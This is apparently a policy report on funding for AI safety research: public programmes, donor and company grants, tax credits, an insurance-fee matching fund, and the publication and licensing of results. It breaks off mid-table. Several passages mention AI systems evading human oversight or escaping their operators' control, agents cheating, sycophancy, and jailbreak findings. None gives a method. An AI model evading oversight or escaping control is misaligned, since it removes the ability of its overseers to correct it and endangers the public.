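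In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20m programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. It funded academic research on how to keep systems that learn from data safe, even in conditions their designers did not expect. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research with military uses, starts from a problem and hires teams to solve it. Its GARD programme dealt with inputs designed to fool AI systems, and released free software for testing defences against them, which lowers the installation cost for everyone who uses it.

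The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, mainly tests models and develops guidance. The European Commission has bought safety work as a service. In 2025 its AI Office invited bids for about €9m of technical help in assessing the risks of advanced models, to support enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50m over five years. Part of its research programme runs through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also supports the Alignment Project. Singapore invested S$50m in a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made the centre its AI safety institute in 2024.

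| Programme | Money | Start | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK AISI and partners) | £27m | 2025 | Alignment and control of advanced AI |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK AISI) | About £4m | 2024 | Risks to services that depend on AI |
| Challenge Fund (UK AISI) | £50,000–£200,000 per project | 2025 | Safeguards, misuse and other security problems |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59m | 2024 | Mathematical assurances of safety |
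| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20m | 2023 | Academic research on safe learning systems |
| AI Office tender (European Commission) | About €9m | 2025 | Help with assessing advanced models |
| AI Safety Institute (Canada) | C$50m over five years | 2024 | Research and international cooperation |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50m | 2022 | Trust technology, later AI safety |

These sums are not strictly comparable, because some cover only grants while others also pay for an institute's staff. The Alignment Project's total also includes contributions from companies and charities.

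A finding often cannot be credited to a single programme. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), a study related to models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, acknowledges the German research ministry, the Canadian institute's programme at CIFAR and three private funders, among others. The work also used computing from Canadian and Swiss public bodies. If each funder counted the paper as its own success, their combined results would include the same discovery several times.

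### Britain's October 2026 plan

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced far more money for AI security than it had given to alignment research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security programmes totalling £415m.

| Programme | £m | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | 40% |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 29% |
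| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | 17% |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 14% |

Biological and cyber defence together receive £295m, or 71%. The biosecurity money includes £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65m for tracking dangerous germs and developing medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200m in support for the laboratory. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), they will provide resources and services, such as credits and model access, rather than cash. The cyber programmes will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems and to defend them.

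None of the four programmes is specifically for alignment research. Any money for alignment would have to come from the £120m given to UK AISI for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say how the institute would divide it, so the plan guarantees nothing for alignment. Even if the institute spent another £27m on alignment grants, that would be 6.5% of the £415m.

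The £295m pays for protection against people who use AI to do harm. It will not reduce what a developer pays to find, install or run a safeguard. Unlike a published safety method, this protection does not rely on careless developers adopting it. A medical countermeasure, for example, is just as effective against a germ that someone designed with an unsafe model. Such protection would do much less against an AI system that escaped its operators' control.

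The government is dealing with that danger mainly through law and emergency planning. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published twelve days before the spending plan, said the government would consider how to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight, and prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents. It also promised support for AI verification, checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems, but did not yet specify an amount.

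### Less American money for science

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional committee in July 2026 that the US government expects to spend less on scientific research overall in 2027, Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Kratsios also promised $5bn to promote the use of AI in science through such things as research awards and scientific datasets. This money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Unless those agencies receive extra funds, they will have less for everything else, including safety research.

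Committee members also asked about nearly $1bn in NSF grants that the government had held up. Kratsios did not know the details but said the NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. For a university laboratory, a late grant can be almost as bad as a refusal, because its researchers may have found other jobs by the time the money arrives.

American agencies now rely heavily on peer review, in which other scientists judge each proposal. Under a proposed rule, political appointees would decide which proposals receive federal money. Kratsios argued that too few proposals now aim at groundbreaking ideas and said that NSF awards would still depend on merit. Thousands of scientists have objected to the rule. Their concern matters especially for safety research, because its findings can reflect badly on companies or policies that a government supports.

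Governments seem to find it easier to pay for uses of AI than for research into making AI systems safe, judging by both the British and American figures. This is understandable, because a minister can show voters a new laboratory or a faster hospital scan more easily than an accident that a safety method prevented.

### Changes of name and leadership

UK AISI and its American counterpart both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain continued to support alignment research through the Alignment Project, which began later that year, but the project's priorities reflect the new emphasis on security. UK AISI asked applicants how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security". Researchers could fit most alignment work under that heading, but those who study fairness or honesty for its own sake might find it harder to make their work fit.

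Leaders have also changed quickly. Chris Fall resigned as head of the American centre in July 2026 after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this left the centre without a permanent director. In September, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned over a role at Anthropic, which, like ARIA, supports the Alignment Project. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes the chair of a parliamentary committee as saying that "questions remain" about conflicts of interest.

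The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September Leung's appointment as vice-chair of UK AISI and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. New leaders may well continue their predecessors' grants, but researchers cannot count on it when they decide whether to hire someone or move to a new field. A multi-year budget, such as Canada's, gives them more assurance than a fund that needs a new decision before every round.

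## Money from donors, AI companies and tax breaks

Donors and AI companies also pay for safety research, and several authors have proposed tax rules or compulsory fees to share its cost. Nearly all of this money goes towards F, the cost of discovery. The arrangements differ in who ends up paying and who decides what researchers study.

### One donor and $160m

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made a grant to Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's departing chief scientist. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

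The grant is worth up to $160m. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108m is the base grant and the other $52m depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The base grant alone is three times the Alignment Project's first round. It includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to other researchers.

Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project announced its awards almost seven months after its launch. A donor can move faster when it already knows whom it wants to fund. But the Alignment Project ran an open competition, which let researchers its funders had never met apply.

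In this arrangement the donor pays the whole cost of discovery, and developers pay nothing. Resolution has only one funder to start with, so the work could end if Coefficient Giving changes its mind. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. The $52m condition protects the donor if Resolution cannot find the 40 to 80 staff it wants within two years.

Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, spreads its money more widely, supporting the Alignment Project and managing a joint call for research on groups of AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the call's terms. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for a project one year at a time, and funding for each further year depends partly on progress. It can pay several years in advance where a university's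 rules or local law require it.

Schmidt Sciences also limits overheads to 10% of an award. Suppose a university's overheads are 40% of a project's direct costs. A $1m award would cover $900,000 of direct costs and $100,000 of overheads, but the real overheads would be $360,000. The university would have to pay the other $260,000, and so share the cost of discovery with the donor.

### What AI companies give

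OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5m (about £5.6m), which is 21% of the £27m fund and enough for about 12 average awards. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the company's own researchers are best placed to do work that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. The company also wants outsiders to try ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems.

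In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British agency ARIA announced a joint call for research proposals, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offers up to $10m for research on what happens when millions of agents from different organisations negotiate and trade with each other. Researchers could propose realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents fail, tests of the systems agents use to prove their identity, or ways to monitor agents after release. Awards go up to $1m for one or two years, so the fund could pay for as few as ten projects. The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

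This was one of the topics that Delaney and colleagues thought might progress slowly without outside money. The call requires applicants to show that a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Like the Challenge Fund's similar rule, this requirement is hard to enforce, but it at least makes applicants explain why a company would not pay for the work.

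Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives computing instead of cash. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers each project up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models further. The company had recently released two models with open weights, which anyone can download and change. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive attempts to train them away, and ways to estimate the worst that someone could do with a model after its release.

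Credits probably cost the company less than their list price, particularly if it has spare computing capacity. Researchers can spend them only on Tinker, so they help most with questions that can be answered by training a model further. Someone else has to pay the researchers' salaries.

### A fair contribution or a way to influence research?

The case for taking money from AI companies is that they create the risk and make money from the products, so they should pay for some of the research. Without OpenAI's £5.6m, the Alignment Project would have funded about 12 fewer projects unless someone else had replaced the money.

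The case against company funding is that a funder can influence research without interfering with any result. Suppose a researcher offers a company two projects, one on helping agents negotiate honestly and one on whether the company's agents cheat more than its competitors' agents. The company can fund only the first, and everything the researcher then publishes may still be true. Researchers who hope for another grant may also learn which projects not to propose.

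Resolution gave similar reasons for staying outside AI companies. Its founders think they may find only obstacles to alignment, and that it would then be easier to raise the alarm from outside. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that researchers who join to do something else get drawn into more urgent work. The founders were raising money for an alternative when they gave these opinions, though in the 2024 count of company papers, most of the research was also in a few topics.

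How much influence a company has depends on the programme's rules. OpenAI says its grant paid for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed, and did not create a new selection process or affect the existing one. This is a good arrangement because UK AISI runs the competition. But the application guidance let partners score proposals by their own criteria, so protection from company influence depends partly on OpenAI choosing not to do so. The UK government named seven members of the advisory board, one of whom worked at an AI company, Google DeepMind, which was not on the published list of funders.

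Funders have more say in the multi-agent call. They consider applications jointly, and whoever pays for a project may add limits or guidance, which the award documents must record. Three papers inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the funders also shaped the questions. However, a company cannot lead a project, a charity manages the process, and researchers normally keep the intellectual property.

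Thinking Machines says its list of topics is deliberately incomplete. It also invites results that could embarrass a company that releases open models, including evidence that lasting safeguards are impossible.

None of these rules stops a company from leaving. If OpenAI did not contribute to another round of the same size, the organisers would have to replace a fifth of the money, and that possibility might influence which projects they choose. Donors can have the same effect, and Resolution gets all its money from one donor. Donors and companies may also become harder to tell apart, because Resolution expects large new gifts from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. People who hold shares in an AI company have a financial interest in its reputation even if they give through a charity.

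A compulsory payment would deal with the threat to leave, because a company could not withdraw the money. A tax credit instead leaves the company in charge of the research and returns part of the cost.

### A tax credit for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed such a credit in 2025. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group wanted Republicans in Congress to include it in that year's budget package.

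Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give developers a 25% tax credit for qualifying research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish the findings, redacted where security requires, and maintain a published policy on how it manages risk as its models improve. The credit would end after ten years.

With a 25% credit, taxpayers would pay a quarter of the cost and the company three quarters. In the earlier example, a method costs $60m to discover and is worth $50m to each of two developers. The credit would lower a developer's cost to $45m, so either could profit from doing the research alone. But the company has to publish, and if sharing the method with its competitor reduced its own gain below $45m, it still wouldn't do the research.

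The proposal is less clear about how much a company would get. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's explanation of the plan, Haykel gives the example of a company that earns $1bn before tax and spends $40m on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10m, as income on which the company would pay no tax. A $10m tax credit would cut the company's tax bill by the full $10m, but exempting $10m of income from the 21% US federal corporate tax would cut it by only $2.1m, or about 5% of the research cost. With the exemption, the $60m discovery would still cost almost $57m, and neither developer would pay for it.

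The credit's effect also depends on whether it covers all the research or only the increase. If a company raised its spending from $39m to $40m and got a credit on the whole amount, taxpayers would pay $10m for $1m of extra research. If the credit covered only the increase, they would pay $0.25m, but the credit would give less to a company that already spends a lot on safety than to one that has neglected it. Under either rule, a company that spent $40m every year would get nothing after the first year, so it would do better to raise its spending a little at a time.

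Companies could also relabel work they would have done anyway. The eight qualifying areas include data privacy and research on how people work with AI, both of which help sell products. The US Treasury and the tax authority would have to decide what work qualifies, with advice from other agencies.

A credit helps small developers less than a grant does. Many young companies make losses and so owe no tax. Haykel suggests that the government could pay them the credit in cash or let them sell it to another company. But the small developer in the example spends only $20m a year on running its models and could hardly find $45m for research, even if it got $15m back later.

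Helping developers can do more harm than just wasting money. Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a government that subsidises one developer. The subsidy often improved safety if that developer cared much more about safety than the others did, but could often do harm if it cared only somewhat more.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026) proposes combining a research credit with a tax benefit for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier draft, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, was harsher and included tax penalties that grew for developers who kept breaking the rules.

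The benefit for customers is unusual because it could help cover use cost, which research grants do not. If a safeguard adds 5% to the price of a product and customers get 5% back, the developer can charge for the safeguard without losing them. Someone has to decide which products are safe enough to qualify, and if the test is poor, the benefit would subsidise products that pass without being safe.

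### A matching fund paid for by developers

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, wants developers to pay for both the research and the risk. Some AI disasters could cause more damage than any company or insurer can pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make developers careful enough. Trout therefore proposes compulsory government insurance. Developers would pay a fee before each large training run, with higher fees for riskier runs.

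To set the fees, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, about how likely various disasters are. It would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents give their own answer and predict what others will answer. The government would pay them more for answers that turn out more common than predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Developers would still want to make the risks look small, so Trout suggests mostly surveying independent experts and perhaps ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

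Some of the fees would go into a fund for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the fund would add money according to a formula that Trout takes from a 2019 paper by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ is the first developer's contribution, c₂ the second's, and so on.

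| Contributions | Sum of square roots | Project's total | Added by the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $16m | 4 | $16m | $0 |
| Two developers give $9m and $1m | 3 + 1 = 4 | $16m | $6m |
| Four developers give $4m each | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | $64m | $48m |

A developer that gives $16m alone gets no extra funding, while four that give $4m each get four times as much research for the same total contribution. The extra funding makes up for spillovers, the benefits of one developer's contribution that go to the others. When all four have given $4m, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's total by about four dollars. If all four benefit equally, that developer gets a quarter of the benefit from those four dollars, which is as much as the whole group would get from one dollar. Each developer therefore has a reason to give as much as would be best for the group.

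The formula would also solve the problem of the $60m method, provided each developer had some way to know that the other would contribute. If both gave $15m, the fund would add $30m, and each would get a method worth $50m to it. But a developer that expected the other to give nothing would refuse to contribute, because it would have to pay the full $60m itself.

Cheating is a serious problem. A company that gives $4m gets no match, but if it secretly splits the money among four organisations that give $1m each, the project receives $16m. Trout acknowledges this danger and warns that contributors might also agree to support each other's projects to get larger matches. Because there are only a few big AI developers, the government could check for fake contributors fairly easily, but the developers could also make such deals more easily.

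The fund might also run out of money. If ten developers each gave $5m to one project, the fund would have to add $450m. A fund with less than that would have to reduce its matches, which would weaken the incentive to contribute.

Under Trout's plan, developers cannot avoid the fee by leaving the programme, which removes one of the objections to company money. They would still choose the projects, so the objection about influence remains. Trout expects the fees to keep their choices useful, because a developer that wants lower fees needs research that reduces the risks in the survey. This works only if the experts can estimate those risks reasonably well. Trout wants more tests of the survey method and the matching formula.

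The arrangements would divide the cost of the $60m discovery as follows, if the developers agreed to take part.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's grant | The donor pays $60m | The donor and the researchers |
| 25% tax credit | One developer pays $45m and taxpayers pay $15m | The developer |
| Tax exemption, as in Haykel's example | One developer pays about $57m and taxpayers pay about $3m | The developer |
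| Trout's matching fund | Two developers pay $15m each, and $30m comes from all developers' fees | The developers |

### How large are these sums?

Most of the grants are small compared with what AI companies spend on research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measured how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher's use in October came to $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is $600,000 over 250 working days.

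An average Alignment Project award is about $600,000. That could pay two researchers for almost two years, while at OpenAI it would cover one researcher's AI use for a year, excluding salary.

| Funding | Amount | Equivalent in AI use by a median OpenAI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Thinking Machines award | $50,000 in credits | 21 working days |
| Average Alignment Project award | About $0.6m | 1 year |
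| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5m | 12.5 years |
| Multi-agent call | Up to $10m | 17 years |
| Alignment Project, first round | About $36m | 60 years |
| Resolution's grant | Up to $160m | 267 years |

OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, so the real cost is lower. The yearly figure also assumes that October was typical, which is unlikely. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that use had recently been growing so fast that one month's figure would soon be out of date. The $600,000 also leaves out the cost of training large models, and it covers all kinds of research, most of which probably has little to do with safety.

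Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe. Grants can still matter when they pay for work that companies neglect. A mathematician may need far less computing than someone who trains models, but Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI for its theoretical work too, because its founders expect most of its impact to come from successfully automating research.

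### More research or higher pay?

Large sums achieve less if they mainly raise researchers' pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that government money often does this. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists changes little when pay rises, because training takes years. So when the government spends more, employers compete for much the same people.

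Using US wage data, Goolsbee found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates of how much extra research the spending produces might be 30 to 50% too high if they don't account for this rise in pay. For example, if the estimate for a programme were $140m of extra research, the true figure might be about $100m.

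Higher pay also affects employers that receive no public money. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, which had to pay electrical engineers more because of government projects elsewhere. This crowding out through wages could happen to a company's safety team even if nobody there knew about the grant.

Suppose safety organisations employ 50 researchers at $200,000 each, for a total of $10m. A donor adds another $10m, and competition for staff raises pay to $250,000. The $20m then employs 80 researchers, 60% more for twice the money.

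Later research supports Goolsbee's concern but suggests that the effect may be smaller. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) found that subsidies raised companies' research spending by about 20% more than research employment. If employment rose by 10%, for example, spending rose by about 12%. That suggests some increase in pay, but most of the money still paid for more research. An earlier version of the paper, which used data from a group of mostly rich countries, found that raising the subsidy rate by one percentage point increased research employment by at least 1% in the long run.

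People seem slow to change fields for money. *Defensive Hiring* compared US patents from 1970 to 2019 with their estimated stock market value. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, only 0.14% more inventors applied for patents there, and since 1996 the figure has been 0.07%.

Funders can also help train new researchers. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, studied funding from the US Department of Energy. Congress often gives a technology more or less money than the department requested, and they used the unpredictable part of these differences to estimate the effect of funding. In their preliminary results, 10% more funding for a technology led to roughly 2 to 4% more PhD dissertations on it, at a cost of $3m to $6m per extra dissertation. At that cost, the Alignment Project's $36m would produce 6 to 12 additional PhDs,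 though it would also pay for other research.

AI safety might find new people more easily than energy research or physics, because it is a small field that can recruit from much larger ones, such as mathematics and computer science. More than 800 applicants competed for the Alignment Project's 60 grants. The shortage is probably worst among experienced researchers. Resolution offers much higher pay than universities and non-profits usually do, and doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of training. Some of its $160m will probably go towards hiring researchers away from other safety organisations, which may then have to pay more to keep their staff.

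Goolsbee's argument also depends on salaries being the main cost of research, and AI may be changing that. If a researcher uses $600,000 worth of AI a year, a funder can buy much more work without hiring anyone. OpenAI asked 101 people how they would trade staff for AI, and The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. This is weak evidence, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents' company sells those agents. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement, so experienced researchers may become more valuable as the rest of the work gets cheaper.

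## Which funded results are made public, and on what terms

When a government or donor pays for a discovery, developers save its cost only if they can get the result. Researchers may never write up a finished project, or they may publish a paper but withhold the code and data needed to repeat the work. A university may patent a published method and charge companies to use it. Sometimes the researchers or their funder decide that a finding is too dangerous to publish.

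Funders can settle much of this in the grant agreement, since researchers have to accept its terms to get the money.

### The Alignment Project's terms

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under DSIT's model agreement for the Alignment Project, an organisation that receives a grant owns everything it produces with the money. In return, DSIT gets a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use the material and to let others use it. The licence is for "supporting other projects", but the agreement defines use broadly enough to include publishing the material and selling products that contain it.

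The department could therefore probably pass a method on to developers even if the researchers wanted to sell it, though the department has no duty to do so. The licence does not cover what the researchers owned before the grant. If a new safeguard builds on a method that a university had patented, developers would still need the university's permission to use the older part.

The model agreement doesn't require researchers to make their papers free to read or to release their code. They can normally spend grant money on publishing. The AI Security Institute accepts papers, code, prototypes and other outputs as a project's results. Each agreement has a section for agreed outcomes, where the institute could ask a particular team to release its software.

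Most academics want to publish even when they don't have to, because their careers depend on it. The lack of a requirement matters more when a project fails. A team whose method didn't work has to send the institute a final report, but the model agreement doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. If three other teams each spent an average award of £450,000 on the same idea, they would spend £1.35m in total on a question that had already been answered.

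DSIT's confidentiality rules probably leave researchers free to publish. They forbid researchers to disclose the department's confidential information, but the results belong to the researchers. A more worrying clause lets the department stop payments or demand its money back if an employee of the funded organisation brings it into disrepute. This is presumably meant for misconduct, but researchers whose findings embarrass the government might wonder whether it applies to them.

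These terms apply only to projects that DSIT pays for, and the project's other funders may set their own. For example, ARIA (2024) attaches separate terms on commercial use to its grants to individuals. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the AI Security Institute said it would depend on the funder and the type of project. An earlier OpenAI alignment grant programme was clearer, as it expected researchers to make their results public by the end of the grant.

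### Stricter rules at UKRI and the NSF

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, also supports the Alignment Project. Under its standard conditions, UKRI normally lets whoever creates intellectual property own it, but requires grant holders to publish their results. The *UK Research and Innovation open access policy* requires peer-reviewed articles to be free to read as soon as they are published, usually under a Creative Commons licence called CC BY. This licence lets anyone copy, adapt or sell the text if they credit its authors. It does not cover patents, so readers may still need a patent holder's permission to use a method described in an article.

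UKRI's policy doesn't cover preprints, the versions researchers post online before peer review, although UKRI encourages them. It also doesn't strictly require authors to share code. Authors must state where readers can find the materials behind an article, which may include code. UKRI wants as few restrictions on these materials as possible, but authors can limit access for reasons such as commercial confidentiality.

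The NSF tightened its public-access rules in January 2026. Researchers used to have up to 12 months after publication to provide a free copy of a paper. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) now requires them to put the accepted manuscript in a public repository by the day of publication. They must also share the data behind the paper unless they have justified an exception in advance.

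The NSF used to encourage researchers to share software, but now it expects them to share it and to charge no more than the extra cost of providing it. That is very close to the price Arrow recommended for knowledge in 1962. Researchers can ask for exceptions here too, for example to protect privacy or their own legitimate interests.

Some journals allow an immediate free copy of a paper only if the author pays a fee. One researcher put the fee at *Nature* at almost $13,000, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*. The January rules let researchers pay such fees from their grants, but a later draft would stop this. Researchers could still publish in journals that allow free copies without a fee.

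| | Alignment Project (DSIT grants) | UKRI | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the results? | The funded organisation | Normally whoever creates them | Normally the funded organisation |
| Must papers be free to read? | No general rule | Yes, on publication | Yes, on publication |
| Must researchers release code? | No general rule | No, but they must say how to get the materials behind a paper | The NSF expects it, with exceptions |

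### Patents on publicly funded inventions

The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses own, patent and license inventions they made with federal grants. The government can use these inventions for free and, in exceptional cases, can use its "march-in rights" to make an owner license an invention to others. Supporters argue that a company may not pay to turn a laboratory invention into a product if competitors can immediately copy it. Coughter reports that US universities received 440 patents in 1981 and 8,706 in 2020, when they also licensed or optioned more than 10,000 inventions. The act probably contributed to this growth, but federal funding for university research also grew substantially.

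One example is PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Its inventors developed it at Stanford University with some NSF support. Stanford patented it and gave Google an exclusive licence.

A university could likewise license a safeguard for AI systems to only one developer. The US government's licence would not help other developers much. *Rules and regulations*, a guide for small businesses with federal research awards, explains that this licence is non-transferable and covers use by or for the United States. The British licence is more useful for spreading a safety method, because DSIT can let other people use the material.

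The case for exclusive licences seems weaker for AI safety than for medicines. A drug company may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials before it can sell anything. The developer in the earlier example could install a known safeguard for $2m, so it would hardly need protection from competitors to justify the expense. An exclusive licence would also leave every other developer's customers without the safeguard.

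The NSF may soon change its position on patents. It has proposed saying that it "generally" applies its standard patent terms, whereas the old text committed it to applying the Bayh-Dole Act's policies to all recipients. *Bayh Dole Coalition Comments on NSF PAPPG Proposed Revisions* (2026) warns that the proposal could lead the agency to break the law. The coalition campaigns for the act, so it has reason to oppose any weakening of it.

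### Safety as a product

The Alignment Project also offers venture capital for what the UK government calls "commercial alignment solutions". Non-profits and universities typically receive grants, while a company may receive an investment in exchange for shares. Private funders provide the venture capital, so taxpayers don't pay for the product. The launch announcement and the project's website don't list any company that has received such an investment, so it is too early to judge the results.

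A university can still use a public grant to develop a safeguard and then set up a company with private investment to sell it. The AI Security Institute confirmed that such spin-offs could apply. If DSIT had paid for the original research, the government would keep its licence to that work, but the licence would not cover improvements the company later made with investors' money.

A company with investors has to earn money, so developers would probably have to buy its safeguard. The best argument for selling it is that having paying customers gives the company a reason to keep the safeguard up to date and to help when something breaks. Researchers often stop maintaining their code when a grant ends, but a safeguard may need changes whenever developers release a new model.

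Some evidence also suggests that companies benefit more from inventions than from papers. The study by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues that found little response to abstract knowledge also found, as Coughter reports, that university inventions reduced companies' research and development costs. The study covered large American companies in many industries, so its findings may not apply to AI developers.

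Whether a product is cheaper than a free method depends on the developer's size. Return to the two developers that spend $20m and $1,000m a year on running their models, and suppose that each would pay $2m to install a free safeguard and $0.3m a year to maintain it. A company offers to do both jobs for 2.5% of running costs. (These prices are invented, and the extra computing costs the same either way.)

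| Cost over five years, in $m | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Install and maintain the free method | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Buy the product | 125 | 2.5 |

The small developer saves $1m by buying the product. The large one would do the work itself if the method were public. If the seller had patented it or kept it secret, the large developer would have to pay the much higher price, invent its own method or go without. So a public method, with paid support for those who want it, would be best for developers. Investors may not like this, because anyone could then compete with the company they had funded.

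Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the product works. The AI Security Institute told applicants that work involving venture capital might face extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive information. A large AI developer could also buy the company and stop selling the safeguard to its competitors.

### When researchers should keep a result secret

Some results are dangerous to publish. A paper that shows how to get past a chatbot's safeguards helps the developer fix them, but it also helps attackers. If the developer can fix the problem quickly, researchers can warn the developer privately and publish a few weeks later, as security researchers often do with software faults. This works less well for models that people can download, because the developer can't fix copies that are already on other people's computers.

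Researchers can also publish most of a result and hold back the dangerous part. In 2024, Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark, which tests whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They removed sensitive information before releasing the questions. Other researchers can still use the benchmark to measure whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model, though the questions may not cover some of the most dangerous facts.

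Safety results that also make AI more capable are harder to handle, because publishing them helps careless developers too. A short delay may not be enough, since there is no particular fault for anyone to fix during that time.

UKRI wants research materials to be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". That is a sensible rule, but it doesn't set a threshold for how dangerous a finding must be before it is withheld. This is especially difficult for companies to judge because they have their own reasons for secrecy. A company may not want to help a competitor, alarm its customers or give evidence to people who might sue it, and it can easily describe any of these as a security concern.

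If a company discovers an attack that also works on its competitors' models, it can warn them privately without telling the public how the attack works. If it doesn't warn them, it is probably keeping the attack secret more to protect its own position than to protect anyone's safety.

Researchers with public grants usually have less to gain from secrecy, unless they hope to sell their results. To withhold a result, they should therefore have to explain what harm publication would do and when they expect the danger to pass. If a result is kept secret, other teams may pay to discover the same thing, and small developers, which are less likely to receive private warnings, may never hear of it.

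### Can export rules stop a result from leaving the country?

Export rules cover knowledge and software as well as physical goods, so a researcher may need a licence to email certain files to a colleague abroad. DSIT and UKRI require the organisations they fund to obey these rules, which mainly concern military technology and "dual-use" technology, meaning technology with civilian and military uses. The rules probably don't cover most alignment methods, but they do cover some tools for breaking into computers.

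Export controls generally exempt published research. British controls do not apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research. The main American rules for dual-use technology also exclude published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and are free to share. A developer in another country can therefore normally read and use a published safety method without an export licence.

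Unpublished work has less protection from export controls. Britain's exemption for basic research covers work without a specific practical aim, which may exclude a project to build a particular safeguard. In the United States, researchers can lose the exemption for fundamental research if they accept a funder's limits on publication. An agreement to keep a result secret may therefore make it harder to share that result privately with a foreign developer that needs it.

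### Four levels of access

For a developer, results fall into four groups. These examples come from different kinds of funders. PageRank is not a safety method, but its history shows how a publicly funded invention can end up with one company.

| Access | Example | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Free to all | Software for testing defences from DARPA's GARD programme | It can download the software and needs only staff and computers to run it |
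| Free to read but costly to use | The study of midtraining by Baines and colleagues | It has to search its own training data for contradictory examples and test how its model behaves |
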